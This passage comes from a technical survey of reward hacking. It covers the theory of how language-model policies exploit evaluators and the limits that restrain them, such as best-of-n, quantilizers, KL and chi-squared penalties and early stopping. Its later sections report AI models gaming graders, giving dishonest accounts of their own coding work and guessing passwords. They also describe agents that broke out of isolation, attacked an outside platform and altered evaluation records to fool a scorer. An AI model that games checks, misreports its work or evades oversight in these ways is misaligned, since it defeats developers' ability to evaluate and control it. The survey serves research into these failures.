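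| Hong and colleagues | At every step | The answer-checking program and the known answers |
| Wu and colleagues | When the policy catches up | A collection of composed music |
| Su and colleagues | Ten times per generator update | Preferences between real videos |

The main objection to online updates as an escape from the theorems is that the theorems can also apply to the source of the evaluator's labels. If the updates work perfectly, the evaluator always agrees with that source about the answers the policy writes, so optimizing against the evaluator amounts to optimizing against the source. If the source is a fixed rule, judge or rater whose verdicts differ from the true reward, it is also a fixed evaluator, and the theorem of Skalse and colleagues applies to it.

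Cooper shows how such an error would spread. Of the 360 solutions that the checking program accepted on the benchmark, 15 were wrong. If the policy wrote a similar wrong solution, the program could select it as a good example, and the reward model would learn to score such solutions highly. The policy would then write more of them, the program would select more as good examples, and the updates would strengthen the exploit instead of removing it.

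Using the system's own judgments as labels makes things worse. Wang and colleagues warn that an evaluator and a policy that adapt only to each other can end up with the same blind spots. They cite URPO, which trains one model as both policy and evaluator. Without human preference data, the model's own reward signals often failed to produce a reliable evaluator.

Labels based on origin are a partial exception. A generated video is labeled as generated however good it looks, so the policy cannot get a false label. But a discriminator trained on these labels measures resemblance to a collection, which may not be what the designer wants. A policy would score well by merely reproducing typical pieces from the collection, and would lose reward if its videos were better than the collection and therefore different from it.

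### A slow evaluator behind a fast one

The reply to this objection is that the source of labels can be much harder to exploit than the evaluator it trains. The reward model has to score every answer, so it must be inexpensive to run. The source labels only a few, so it can use a larger model, outside tools or a careful human expert. In the Dynalize experiments, the policy writes 2,560 answers between one penalty and the next, and the large model reads 32 of them, or one in 80. At that rate, a source that costs twenty times as much per answer as the reward model would add only 25 percent to the total cost of judging.

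The policy also receives much less information about the source. In the experiments of Wolf and colleagues, the policy gets a reward model's score for every answer, but it learns about the gold model only through 1,000 choices per round, which carry at most 1,000 bits.

How much online updates help depends on whether the source of the labels makes rare or common mistakes. If one in 10,000 answers fools the source, a batch of 1,000 labeled answers contains such an answer less than 10 percent of the time. Most updates therefore don't pass the mistake on to the reward model, but once one does, the policy can amplify it. If raters favor lists or flattery, the reward model learns that preference from almost every batch. Online updates therefore defend well against the reward model's own errors but poorly against widespread errors in the labels.

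The experiments provide little evidence about policies exploiting the source of the labels. Wolf and colleagues use their gold model both to supply labels and to measure success, so a policy that exploited the gold model would still score well. The reward-repair experiments have the same limitation. Dynalize was tested on a separate benchmark and still lost some quality late in training, but the reward model or behaviors that the penalties missed could have caused the decline.

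### When repeated retraining settles

Even with perfect labels, repeated retraining may never converge, because each new evaluator changes the policy, which changes the data for the next evaluator. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study this loop for any model whose predictions influence what it predicts. Their example is a bank that charges a high interest rate to a borrower it considers risky, which makes default more likely.

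Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ the distribution of data that results from using it. For RLHF, these are the reward model's parameters and the labeled answers of a policy trained against it. Retraining chooses the best model for the latest data:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on a data point $z$. A model is stable if retraining on the data it gives rise to returns the same model.

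Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures how far the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit, $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum, and $\beta$ measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes with the parameters or the data. (None of these is the KL penalty.) Each round then reduces the distance to the stable model by at least a constant factor. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction (2026)* stresses that the guarantee no longer holds if any of its conditions fails.

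Retraining can shrink a reward model's error or make it grow, as a simple example shows. Let $\theta$ be the error in how many points the model gives for length. If $\theta$ is positive, the policy writes rambling answers, raters reject the longest ones, and the retrained model underrates length. Suppose each round changes the error from $\theta$ to $-a\theta$. With $a = 0.5$, an error of 1 becomes −0.5, then 0.25, and approaches zero. With $a = 1.2$, it becomes −1.2, then 1.44, and keeps growing in size.

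Pooling the data dampens these swings. If the reward model fits the average of all rounds so far, the errors for $a = 1.2$ are 1, −1.2, 0.12 and 0.03. This may be another reason pooled data did best in Wolf and colleagues' experiments.

Smaller updates alone do not guarantee stability. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction (2020)* shows that when $\varepsilon \ge \gamma/\beta$, retraining by one gradient step at a time can fail to reach a stable model, whatever the step sizes. A stable model may not even exist. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction (2026)* gives an example in which decisions depend on whether a prediction crosses a threshold, so a tiny change in the model can change the data abruptly. Best-of-n can cause the same kind of abrupt change, since it switches to a different answer as soon as that answer's score becomes the highest.

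A KL penalty makes the policy respond more gradually to changes in the evaluator's scores. In the exact solution, one extra point of score multiplies an answer's relative weight by 7.4 when the penalty strength is 0.5, and by almost 500 million when it is 0.05. A weak penalty therefore makes it harder for the evaluator to settle, as well as letting the policy move further.

These theorems don't apply directly to neural reward models, because their loss doesn't have the required shape. The theorems also assume that the same reward model always leads to the same data. That is roughly true if every round restarts from the original policy, but if training continues from the latest policy, the new answers depend on the whole history of earlier evaluators.

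### Why a stable point can be a bad one

A stable model is the best one for the data it has produced, but another model might have produced data on which it did better still. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. A feature $X$ is 1 or −1, the chance of heads is $\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$, and the model predicts $\tfrac12 + \theta X$. The prediction itself influences the coin through $\varepsilon$. The stable and the best values of $\theta$ are

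$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \frac{\mu}{1-\varepsilon}, \qquad \theta_{\text{best}} = \frac{\mu}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With $\mu = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, retraining from 0.2 gives 0.25, then 0.2625, and settles at about 0.267. The average squared error there is 0.179. The best value is 0.4, which lowers the error to 0.170 because it makes the coin more predictable, even though it exaggerates the bias.

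The difference is small here, and Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and best models are always close if the loss doesn't change too quickly with the data. Without that condition, the gap can be arbitrarily large. *Outside the Echo Chamber (2021)* constructs problems in which the only stable model is the worst one. In its example, this happens when $\varepsilon$ is between $\gamma/2\beta$ and $\gamma/\beta$. The convergence theorem still holds in that range, so retraining converges to the worst model.

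Even a reward model that is best in this sense may be no use to the designer, because the loss measures how well the model predicts the labels, not how good the policy's answers are. Suppose a policy writes persuasive falsehoods that the raters can't detect. The reward model can then predict every label correctly while the policy continues to exploit the raters, and retraining on more labels from the same raters won't change that.

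## Restricting what the policy can reach

Retraining can't remove exploits that the raters fail to notice. Restricting the policy may still help, because it doesn't require anyone to know what the exploits are. The evaluator's errors remain, but the restriction keeps the policy from exploiting them often.

The geometric theorems assume that an attacker can move to any point within some distance, and restricting the policy can make that assumption false. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues applies even very close to the reference policy, but developers can try to limit how common exploits become or how much they reduce true reward.

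### Best-of-n and quantilizers

Best-of-n can return an answer only if the reference policy generates it in one of $n$ draws. This makes any answer, or kind of answer, at most $n$ times as likely as in a single draw. If the reference policy produces an exploit once in a million answers, best-of-64 returns it at most 0.0064 percent of the time, even if the evaluator scores it above everything else.

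Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL divergence of best-of-n is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which many papers had treated as the exact value. If a model has only two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the bound is 3.2 nats at $n = 64$ and grows without limit as $n$ increases.

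The factor of $n$ applies to one round of selection. If developers repeatedly train the policy to imitate its best-of-64 answers, the factors multiply. After three rounds, an answer can be up to 262,144 times as likely as it was at the start, and the one-in-a-million exploit can make up as much as 26 percent of all answers.

A quantilizer applies the same kind of limit directly. It takes the actions that a reference policy or a human demonstrator might choose, ranks them by proxy score, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, proposed quantilizers. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent without this limit that maximizes its stock market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash.

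A quantilizer makes no action more than $1/q$ times likelier than it is in the demonstrations. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates and extends the guarantee that follows from this. If the proxy leaves out some harms, and the demonstrations cause $k$ of such harm on average, the quantilizer causes at most $k/q$ on average. With $k = 0.001$ and $q = 1/64$, the limit is 0.064. Among all strategies that make no action more than $1/q$ times likelier, the quantilizer has the best guaranteed performance.

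The guarantee requires an upper limit on the benefits that the proxy leaves out. Without one, the demonstrations could contain great harms and equally great benefits that cancel out on average, and the quantilizer might select only the harms. Carey proves that, in this case, imitating the demonstrations is the only strategy with any guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. In one, a robot that should hop forward was rewarded for leaning forward, and an agent trained on this reward leaned over and fell. Quantilizers outperformed the reward-trained agent on all three tasks. The one with $q = 0.01$ clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving and at video pinball, which was the only task where the guarantee applied. Quantilizers had to learn from a limited number of demonstrations. For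 example, the top 1 percent of the 380 pinball games would be only about four games.

### What a KL limit allows

Because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the increase in an answer's probability, a KL limit doesn't cap the increase for any one answer. If an exploit has probability $p_0$ under the reference policy, raising its share to $p$ requires a divergence of at least

$$p\log\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}$$

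A policy with a KL allowance of about 6.2 nats can produce the one-in-a-million exploit half the time. The table compares best-of-n with the worst policy that has the same allowance.

| Answers drawn | Highest share of exploits with best-of-n | KL divergence, at most | Highest share for any policy within that divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0004% | 0.64 | 6% |
| 64 | 0.0064% | 3.17 | 27% |
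| 1,000 | 0.1% | 5.91 | 48% |

Two policies at the same KL divergence can therefore have very different risks. Reinforcement learning under a KL limit may use all of the permitted divergence on one rare exploit, which best-of-n cannot do.

A KL limit bounds how much true reward the policy can lose. If the true reward lies between 0 and 1, a policy within $d$ nats of the reference has an expected true reward at most $\sqrt{d/2}$ below the reference's, by Pinsker's inequality. At 0.02 nats the bound is 0.1, but from 2 nats onward it is at least 1 and no longer rules out any loss.

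A KL penalty can also limit how much likelier each answer becomes, provided the scores have a fixed range $S$. With penalty strength $\beta$, the exact solution makes no answer more than $e^{S/\beta}$ times as likely as it was under the original policy. For $S = 1$ and $\beta = 0.24$, this cap is roughly the same as that of best-of-64.

### Errors with heavy tails

If the score has no fixed range, even a tiny KL divergence from the reference policy can allow an enormous average score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for heavy-tailed scores, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially. Whenever scores under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, some policy can reach any chosen average score while keeping its KL divergence below any chosen limit above zero.

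Suppose the chance that the evaluator's error exceeds $x$ is $1/x^2$. An error above one million then occurs once in a trillion answers. A policy that gives 0.1 percent of its answers errors near one million gains about 1,000 points of average score, at a cost of

$$0.001 \log\frac{0.001}{10^{-12}} + 0.999\log 0.999 \approx 0.02 \text{ nats}$$

If the true reward lies between 0 and 1, changing 0.1 percent of the answers can move its average by at most 0.001. The policy can raise the evaluator's average score even further with rarer, larger errors. If 0.01 percent of its answers have errors near 100 million, the average score rises by about 10,000 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.003 nats.

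Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that optimization achieves nothing, because the true reward is almost unchanged at such small divergences. Under a KL penalty, the objective has no maximum because the rescaling factor $Z(x)$ in the exact solution is infinite.

The theorem shows that these policies exist, but training may never find them, since a one-in-a-trillion answer would almost never turn up by chance. Developers can also rule out the problem by clipping scores to a fixed range. But clipping can introduce an error if the true reward has extreme values, as trading profits do. An agent trained on clipped profits would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a gigantic one if both fell below the range.

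### Errors with light tails

The result reverses if the error is independent of the true reward and both have tails as thin as a normal distribution's. The optimal policy's weights multiply one factor for true reward by another for error, so when the two are independent, the error factor doesn't change the average true reward. The policy achieves the same true reward as it would with a perfect evaluator and the same $\beta$, but moves further from the reference.

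With variances of 1 and $\beta = 0.5$, the average true reward rises by 2 and so does the average error. The KL divergence is 4 nats, half of it spent on error. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the true reward grows without limit. (Kwa and colleagues state this for all light tails, but it needs tails thinner than any exponential curve. With exponential tails, no optimal policy exists once the penalty is weak enough.)

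Independence is the more doubtful condition. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality is normally distributed with variance 1. Answers within one standard deviation of average quality have errors with variance 4, and all other answers have none. The evaluator is unbiased at every level of quality. But a score of 10 requires either ten standard deviations of quality or less than five of error, so almost every answer with that score is a middling one that the evaluator overrates. As the cutoff for the score rises, the average quality above it approaches 1 and goes no higher. (The paper gives this limit as 0, but among the overrated answers, the better ones need less error to pass.)

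Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores of the Llama texts were close to normally distributed, as were the smaller model's scores for random tokens. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens were heavy-tailed.

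They also searched for token sequences that Starling overrated. A policy that used the best one 1 percent of the time would gain about 0.02 points of average score and move 13 nats from the Llama model, which is a very small gain for that distance. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it may have missed much larger errors. Both models are also small and several years old.

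True reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, even though open reward models appear to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that error and quality are dependent, because features that raise the error may also make an answer worse. They conclude that a KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

### Penalties for leaving the evaluator's training data

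Reward models usually learn from comparisons of the reference policy's answers, so their errors are best controlled on answers that this policy often writes. The chi-squared divergence penalizes rare answers far more heavily than KL does:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] - 1$$

Chi-squared divergence averages the increase in probability itself instead of its logarithm. In the heavy-tailed example, the policy with a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about one million. A policy with the same chi-squared divergence as best-of-64, about 31, can produce the one-in-a-million exploit 0.56 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for a policy that matches best-of-64 in KL divergence.

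A chi-squared limit also ensures that optimization raises the evaluator's average error by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ times the error's standard deviation under the reference policy. The optimal policy under a chi-squared penalty gives an answer extra weight in proportion to its score, whereas under a KL penalty the weight grows exponentially with the score.

*Correlated Proxies* turns this into a guarantee about true reward. Let $r$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward on the reference policy's behavior, and let $G$ be the policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference. Measured in standard deviations, the gain in true reward is at least

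$$\frac{1}{r}\left(G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Training can then maximize the proxy reward minus a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The bound holds only if the reference policy has some chance, however small, of doing anything the trained policy does. The bound can also be negative, in which case it doesn't guarantee any improvement.

In tasks with many steps, the penalty has to cover the situations a policy reaches as well as the actions it takes in each. A policy for treating diabetes can stay close to the reference at every step, giving slightly less insulin each time, and still drive the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Changes in probability also multiply across steps, so if each of 20 actions in a harmful sequence becomes twice as likely, the whole sequence becomes about a million times more likely. *Correlated Proxies* therefore penalizes differences between the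 policy's visit counts and the reference's, which a discriminator estimates from their behavior.

These are the true rewards in five tests, where higher is better. For chat answers, a larger reward model stands in for the true reward. Each chat answer is a single step, so the two kinds of penalty cover the same thing.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on visits |
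|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic rules | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chat answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up worse than the reference. Both penalties prevented the collapse, but on the insulin and pandemic rules tasks, policies trained with the usual KL penalty did barely better than the reference or slightly worse. The researchers chose each penalty's strength by checking the true reward, which developers normally can't do.

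*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* considers every reward function with correlation $r$ and derives the exact worst case:

$$rG - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - G^2}$$

The second term now counts only the movement that doesn't raise the proxy reward. With $r = 0.8$, $G = 1$ and $\chi^2 = 1.5$, the guaranteed gain is 0.38, compared with 0.33 under the earlier bound. With $r = 0.4$, the two bounds are −0.25 and −0.31. The new robust bound is tighter, but it guarantees an improvement in exactly the same cases as the earlier one, when $G^2 > (1-r^2)\chi^2$.

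In experiments, policies trained on the exact worst case had better worst-case rewards and roughly similar true rewards. The correlation has to be guessed, and the researchers tried several values before settling on ones from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. They also found that the earlier method trained its discriminator too little, so its policies sometimes entered situations that the reference policy never visits, where the correlation gives no information about the true reward. Training the discriminator longer greatly reduced this.

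### When to stop

Early stopping limits the policy by ending optimization before the true reward falls. Limiting the number of steps doesn't by itself bound the damage, so developers need to know when the true reward peaks. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted much like early stopping in their experiments. The penalty didn't raise the gold score a policy reached at a given divergence, though they cautioned that this might depend on the training settings.

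Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study methods with a single setting for the strength of optimization, such as $n$ in best-of-n. They prove that as this setting increases, the average true reward changes direction at most once. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Only rising and then falling is reward hacking, so the theorem does not show that hacking must occur, although they title it "Inevitability of Reward Hacking". In smooth cases, the pattern depends on whether true reward rises or falls with the proxy score at the lowest and highest proxy scores.

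The theorem as published covers any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Rank the answers by proxy score, and suppose that the bottom 60 percent are good, the next 39 percent are bad, and the top 1 percent are good except for the highest-scoring hundredth of them. Counting 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, the average true reward is

$$0.6^n + 0.9999^n - 0.99^n$$

This falls from 0.61 with one draw to 0.09 with eight, rises to 0.95 at about 460, and falls again to 0.37 at 10,000. The published proof applies a result about fixed functions to a function that changes with $n$. For best-of-n, the conclusion does hold if the average true reward, plotted against the proxy's ranking, changes direction at most once. A reward model that is reliable except at its highest scores meets that condition.

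Khalaf and colleagues use the single peak to choose $n$. They collect answers with both proxy and true scores, convert each proxy score to a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, and solve

$$\int_0^1 r^*(u)\,(1+n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

where $r^*(u)$ is the average true reward at rank $u$. The left side is the rate at which true reward changes with $n$. For example, if true reward equals rank up to 0.99 and is zero above that, the best choice is nine or ten draws, with an average true reward of 0.81. With 64 draws it is 0.51, and with 1,000 it is almost zero, even though the evaluator is wrong about only one answer in a hundred.

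The method needs samples of the true reward. A stronger judge can supply them, but the threshold's quality then depends on the judge's accuracy. The samples must also include enough top-ranked answers to show where the proxy fails. Khalaf and colleagues tested the method with small reward models trained on a gold model's labels, and it found settings near the peak. When the proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, it was best to use the reference policy unchanged.

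Each reinforcement learning update can change the policy in many directions, not just along a path controlled by a single setting, so a fall in true reward during training could be temporary. Developers can still grade saved versions of the policy with a stronger judge and keep the best. In Yang and colleagues' medical experiment, that would have meant stopping near step 240.

### What a tight limit gives up

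All of these limits restrict excellent answers as well as exploits. If the reference policy finds a correct proof once in a million attempts, best-of-64 returns that proof at most 0.0064 percent of the time. Increasing the number of samples $n$ makes both the proof and the exploit easier to reach.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that no selection method can avoid this trade. They compare the method's result with that of a better policy whose answers the reference policy writes less often. The measure of that rarity is $C = 1 + \chi^2$. For any method and any attainable $C$ of at least 16, there are a true reward, a reward model with mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$ on the reference policy's answers, and a policy within that $C$ that beats the method by at least

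$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

With an error of 0.01 and $C = 64$, the shortfall is 0.2 when the true reward can range from 0 to 1. More sampling doesn't remove it. The evaluator's scores for rare answers could be wrong with little effect on its average error, so no method can reliably identify which rare answers are worth choosing.

The choice of method still matters. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-$n$ can fall short of the best achievable guarantee and gets worse when $n$ grows too large. Their alternative draws many answers and uses a chi-squared penalty to decide which to accept. On grade-school math problems, accuracy under best-of-$n$ rose and then fell as $n$ grew, while the penalized method kept its gains.

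Limiting a policy can sacrifice much of the reward it could otherwise earn. On the pandemic task, a policy trained on the true reward scored −2.65, whereas the best penalized policy scored −10.24 and the reference policy −12.26. The loss was small on the insulin task, where the policy trained on the true reward scored −43.4 and the best penalized policy −47.6. The size of the loss thus depends on whether good behavior is already common under the reference policy.

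Training a model to reason at length is meant to produce behavior that the starting model rarely shows, so a tight limit on the policy is especially harmful there. Wang and colleagues still present the KL penalty as part of standard RLHF, but developers of reasoning models were divided over it in 2025. DeepSeek kept a KL term in the objective for its R1 model. ByteDance and Tsinghua University dropped the term from DAPO, their open training recipe, on the grounds that a reasoning model has to move far from where it began.

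Recipes without the term usually still limit the size of each update, but many small updates can increase a rare exploit's share to half of all answers, as in the earlier example of the race between exploits and updates.

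## What exploitation remains in large training runs

Most experiments on the four remedies use policies of a few billion parameters, score a single piece of text, and measure success with a gold reward model. Developers of the most capable models train far larger policies that can work for hours with software tools, and they repair their graders during training. These differences could make the experimental estimates too high or too low.

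### What the controlled experiments leave out

A gold model is itself a learned reward model, and it never changes. If it shares an error with the proxy, such as overvaluing lists, exploiting that error counts as progress in the experiment, and the remedy being tested looks better than it is.

The bias reverses if a policy writes good answers unlike any in the gold model's training data and the gold model scores them too low. Real raters can also notice a trick and start marking it down. A fixed gold model never does this, so the experiments may understate what online updates can achieve. Wahi points out that true reward is an idealization in any study and recommends that researchers state what their independent measure covers.

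Experiments with small policies could also understate or overstate how much larger ones exploit their evaluators. A more capable policy can write more persuasive falsehoods and find loopholes a small one would never sample. But it can also solve more problems honestly, which leaves it less to gain from cheating. Gao and colleagues found that policy size made little difference, though their largest policy had only 6 billion parameters.

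Leaving tools out of an experiment removes a class of exploits, because a policy that only writes text can't open the file that holds the answers. Tools help the evaluator too, since a grader that runs a program has better evidence than one that only reads it. Some experiments exaggerate the danger on purpose, by weakening the KL penalty or training well past the point where a developer would stop. Nobody knows how these biases add up, but shared errors and missing tools look the most serious, and both make the experimental results too optimistic.

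### Rates across successive models

Exploits like those in the small experiments also occur in commercial systems. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey published by MIRI, reports that OpenAI built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" persona. The reward model slightly favored answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the trained model mentioned them more. OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on that model's answers, and several versions of ChatGPT mentioned goblins excessively.

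Most measured rates of exploitation come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, compares cheating during the training of every model Anthropic has released since Claude Opus 4.6. The table adds three comparisons from tests after training. One comes from *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), in which the consultancy Digital Applied summarizes an earlier system card, one from Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of security incidents, and one from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) by the independent researcher peralice.

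| What counts as a failure | Earlier models | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating that earned reward in training on coding tasks | 0.12–0.44% (Opus 4.6 to Fable 5) | 0.06% (Mythos 5.1) |
| A false account of its own work, in training environments shared by the models | 0.59% (Opus 4.6) | 0.18% (Mythos 5.1) |
| A dishonest summary of its coding work, in a test | 65.2% (Sonnet 4.6) | 4.6% (Fable 5) |
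| A severely harmful act in a replica of a security exercise | about 80% (Mythos 5) | about 30% (Opus 5, Mythos 5.1) |
| Cheating in environments built to tempt the model | about 30% (Opus 5.5) | about 10% (Fable 5.2) |

For the first row, Anthropic had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, read samples from every stage of training. It looked for attempts to get answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials, and judged whether each attempt had earned reward. Attempts were far more common than rewarded cheating. On environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with recent models, Claude Opus 4.8 flagged attempts in 20 to 28 percent of episodes, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate. If that rate and the figure in the first row described the same episodes, about one in 300 of Mythos 5.1's attempts would have earned reward.

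A rate of 0.06 percent, or about one episode in 1,700, is still high enough for reinforcement learning to amplify. A batch of 512 would contain a rewarded cheat roughly every three steps. If all of them were the same exploit and its odds grew by 10 percent per step, as in the earlier example of the race between exploits and updates, it would make up half of all episodes within 80 steps. But the rate stayed roughly stable throughout training, perhaps because the rewarded cheats were too varied to reinforce one another or because other parts of training worked against them.

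### How much the test matters

The rate of exploitation depends far more on the test than on the model. Sonnet 4.6 gave dishonest summaries in 65.2 percent of cases in one test, but the classifier for false accounts flagged only 0.46 percent of the model's training episodes in the shared environments. Anthropic designed that classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, and most training episodes may offer little reason to lie. Opus 4.6 earned reward by cheating in less than half a percent of its coding episodes. But Rogero reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found that Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark.

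Problems with no legitimate solution make a cleaner test, since any solution that passes must be a hack. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview hacked impossible coding problems 37.5 percent of the time in one condition and 20 percent in another, the lowest rates among the models compared.

Asking a model not to cheat has had little effect in some tests. Rogero reproduces 2025 results from METR in which a model hacked a task in 80 percent of attempts under the original prompt. The rate was still 80 percent when the prompt added "Please do not cheat", and it was 95 percent when the prompt asked the model to use only methods the designer likely intended. None of the four added instructions brought the rate below 70 percent.

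The survey also finds no consistent relation between capability and cheating. The company Cursor found that more capable models generally cheat more, except among OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench, a benchmark of impossible tasks, found the same pattern, except among Claude models. SpecBench, which uses long coding tasks, found that more capable models cheat less. Difficulty may explain part of the disagreement, because some models that behave well on standard tasks cheat on harder versions of them. In June 2026, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested on the same software tasks.

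### Repairs that came late

Coding graders have been repaired for years. Anthropic found much more wrong with a newer kind of training, in which a model operates a computer through its screen. Some tasks opened on a login page without giving the model a password, and the model could earn reward by guessing one. Reviewers noticed this relatively early in the training of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic then built a test from environments without this fault, and every production Claude model tried to guess a password in every attempt. In about 20 percent of attempts, Mythos 5.1 also did something more serious to its environment.

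Anthropic concludes that the behavior had generalized from the faulty tasks. But all the models did it every time, so the test can't show how much those tasks contributed. On a separate test of other hacks, such as searching for answer files, Mythos 5.1 cheated about 15 percent of the time.

An audit then found that around half of the computer-use environments either rewarded hacking or made it possible. Anthropic removed them from future runs until it could improve them. It had tested new environments for exploits before using them, but with older models that couldn't find all the hacks a newer model would. It also hadn't rechecked old environments when its testing improved. It has since found that weaker models catch more of these hacks when given much more computing time and better instructions. Zeng and colleagues relied on the same idea when they used a weak model to harden test suites.

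Blocking one exploit can also lead a policy to try another. Rogero reports that when the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, their agents tried to get around the block with other commands. The developers also found that monitoring and penalizing particular patterns of hacking during training reduced the behavior but did not eliminate it.

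Exploits that earn reward can affect more than the tasks where they occur. In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. According to Rogero's summary, deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research all became much more common after a model learned to hack. Further training with human feedback covered situations like casual conversation, and it removed the bad behavior there but not in more complex tasks.

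"Inoculation prompting" worked better. Developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, so a model that hacks is following instructions instead of learning to break them. This limits how far the bad behavior spreads but doesn't fix the evaluator's errors. Researchers don't fully understand why it works, and later work has found gaps in it.

### Agents that act on their evaluator

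In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the incident, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents their findings. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored, not to steal answers.

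Many of these agents were mistakenly given impossible tasks. Within hours they had worked out how to produce answers that would pass, but they believed the scorer would also check the record of their work and reject answers obtained the wrong way. They therefore looked for ways to change the task, the scorer or the record. About 7 percent of the roughly 1,300 records the investigators examined contained some altered output, all of it in small tests. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer, not people. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's scorer never checked the record.

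The investigation mainly covered one week and did not examine how the behavior arose in training. Rogero describes part of the background, based on a talk by OpenAI staff. For more than two months, models in training had exploited an internal software system, first to pass messages and later to gain control of it. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. The company fixed the flaws and continued training, and within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system.

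Wang and colleagues call this environment-level exploitation, in contrast to exploiting a judge's preferences. The four remedies assume that an output $y$ earns a score $r(x,y)$ and has no other effect on the scoring. An agent that can change its evaluator earns

$$r_{e(y)}(x,y)$$

where $e(y)$ is the state of the evaluator, including its code and the records it reads, after the agent has acted. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues can still apply to this combined function, but the remedies change only $r$ or the policy and leave $e$ open to attack:

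- An ensemble protects against errors that its members don't share. If all of them read the same altered record, they all make the same mistake, and an agent that can change the final score doesn't need to fool any of them.
- Adversarial training teaches a reward model to score bad outputs lower. The lesson has no effect if the agent bypasses the reward model, and the repair that would help is a change to the software's security.
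- Online updates need true samples of what the policy does. If the agent has altered the record, a careful expert will label events that never happened.
- A KL penalty limits changes in the probabilities of tokens, not their effects. An action that is common in honest work, such as opening a file, can expose an answer key if the permissions are wrong.

Best-of-n has a further weakness here, because keeping only one attempt does not undo any changes the others have already made to the scorer.

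Restricting what an agent can reach still works if the restriction applies to the environment, for example when grading runs on a separate machine. This is a different kind of limit from those in the theorems. Wahi makes a similar distinction, counting access to files as a change to a system's environment even if granting it takes only one line of text.

This behavior resembles what Wang and Huang conjecture about capable agents degrading their own evaluation. It doesn't confirm their threshold, because many of these agents couldn't have succeeded legitimately with any amount of effort.

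### Better graders or better-hidden exploits

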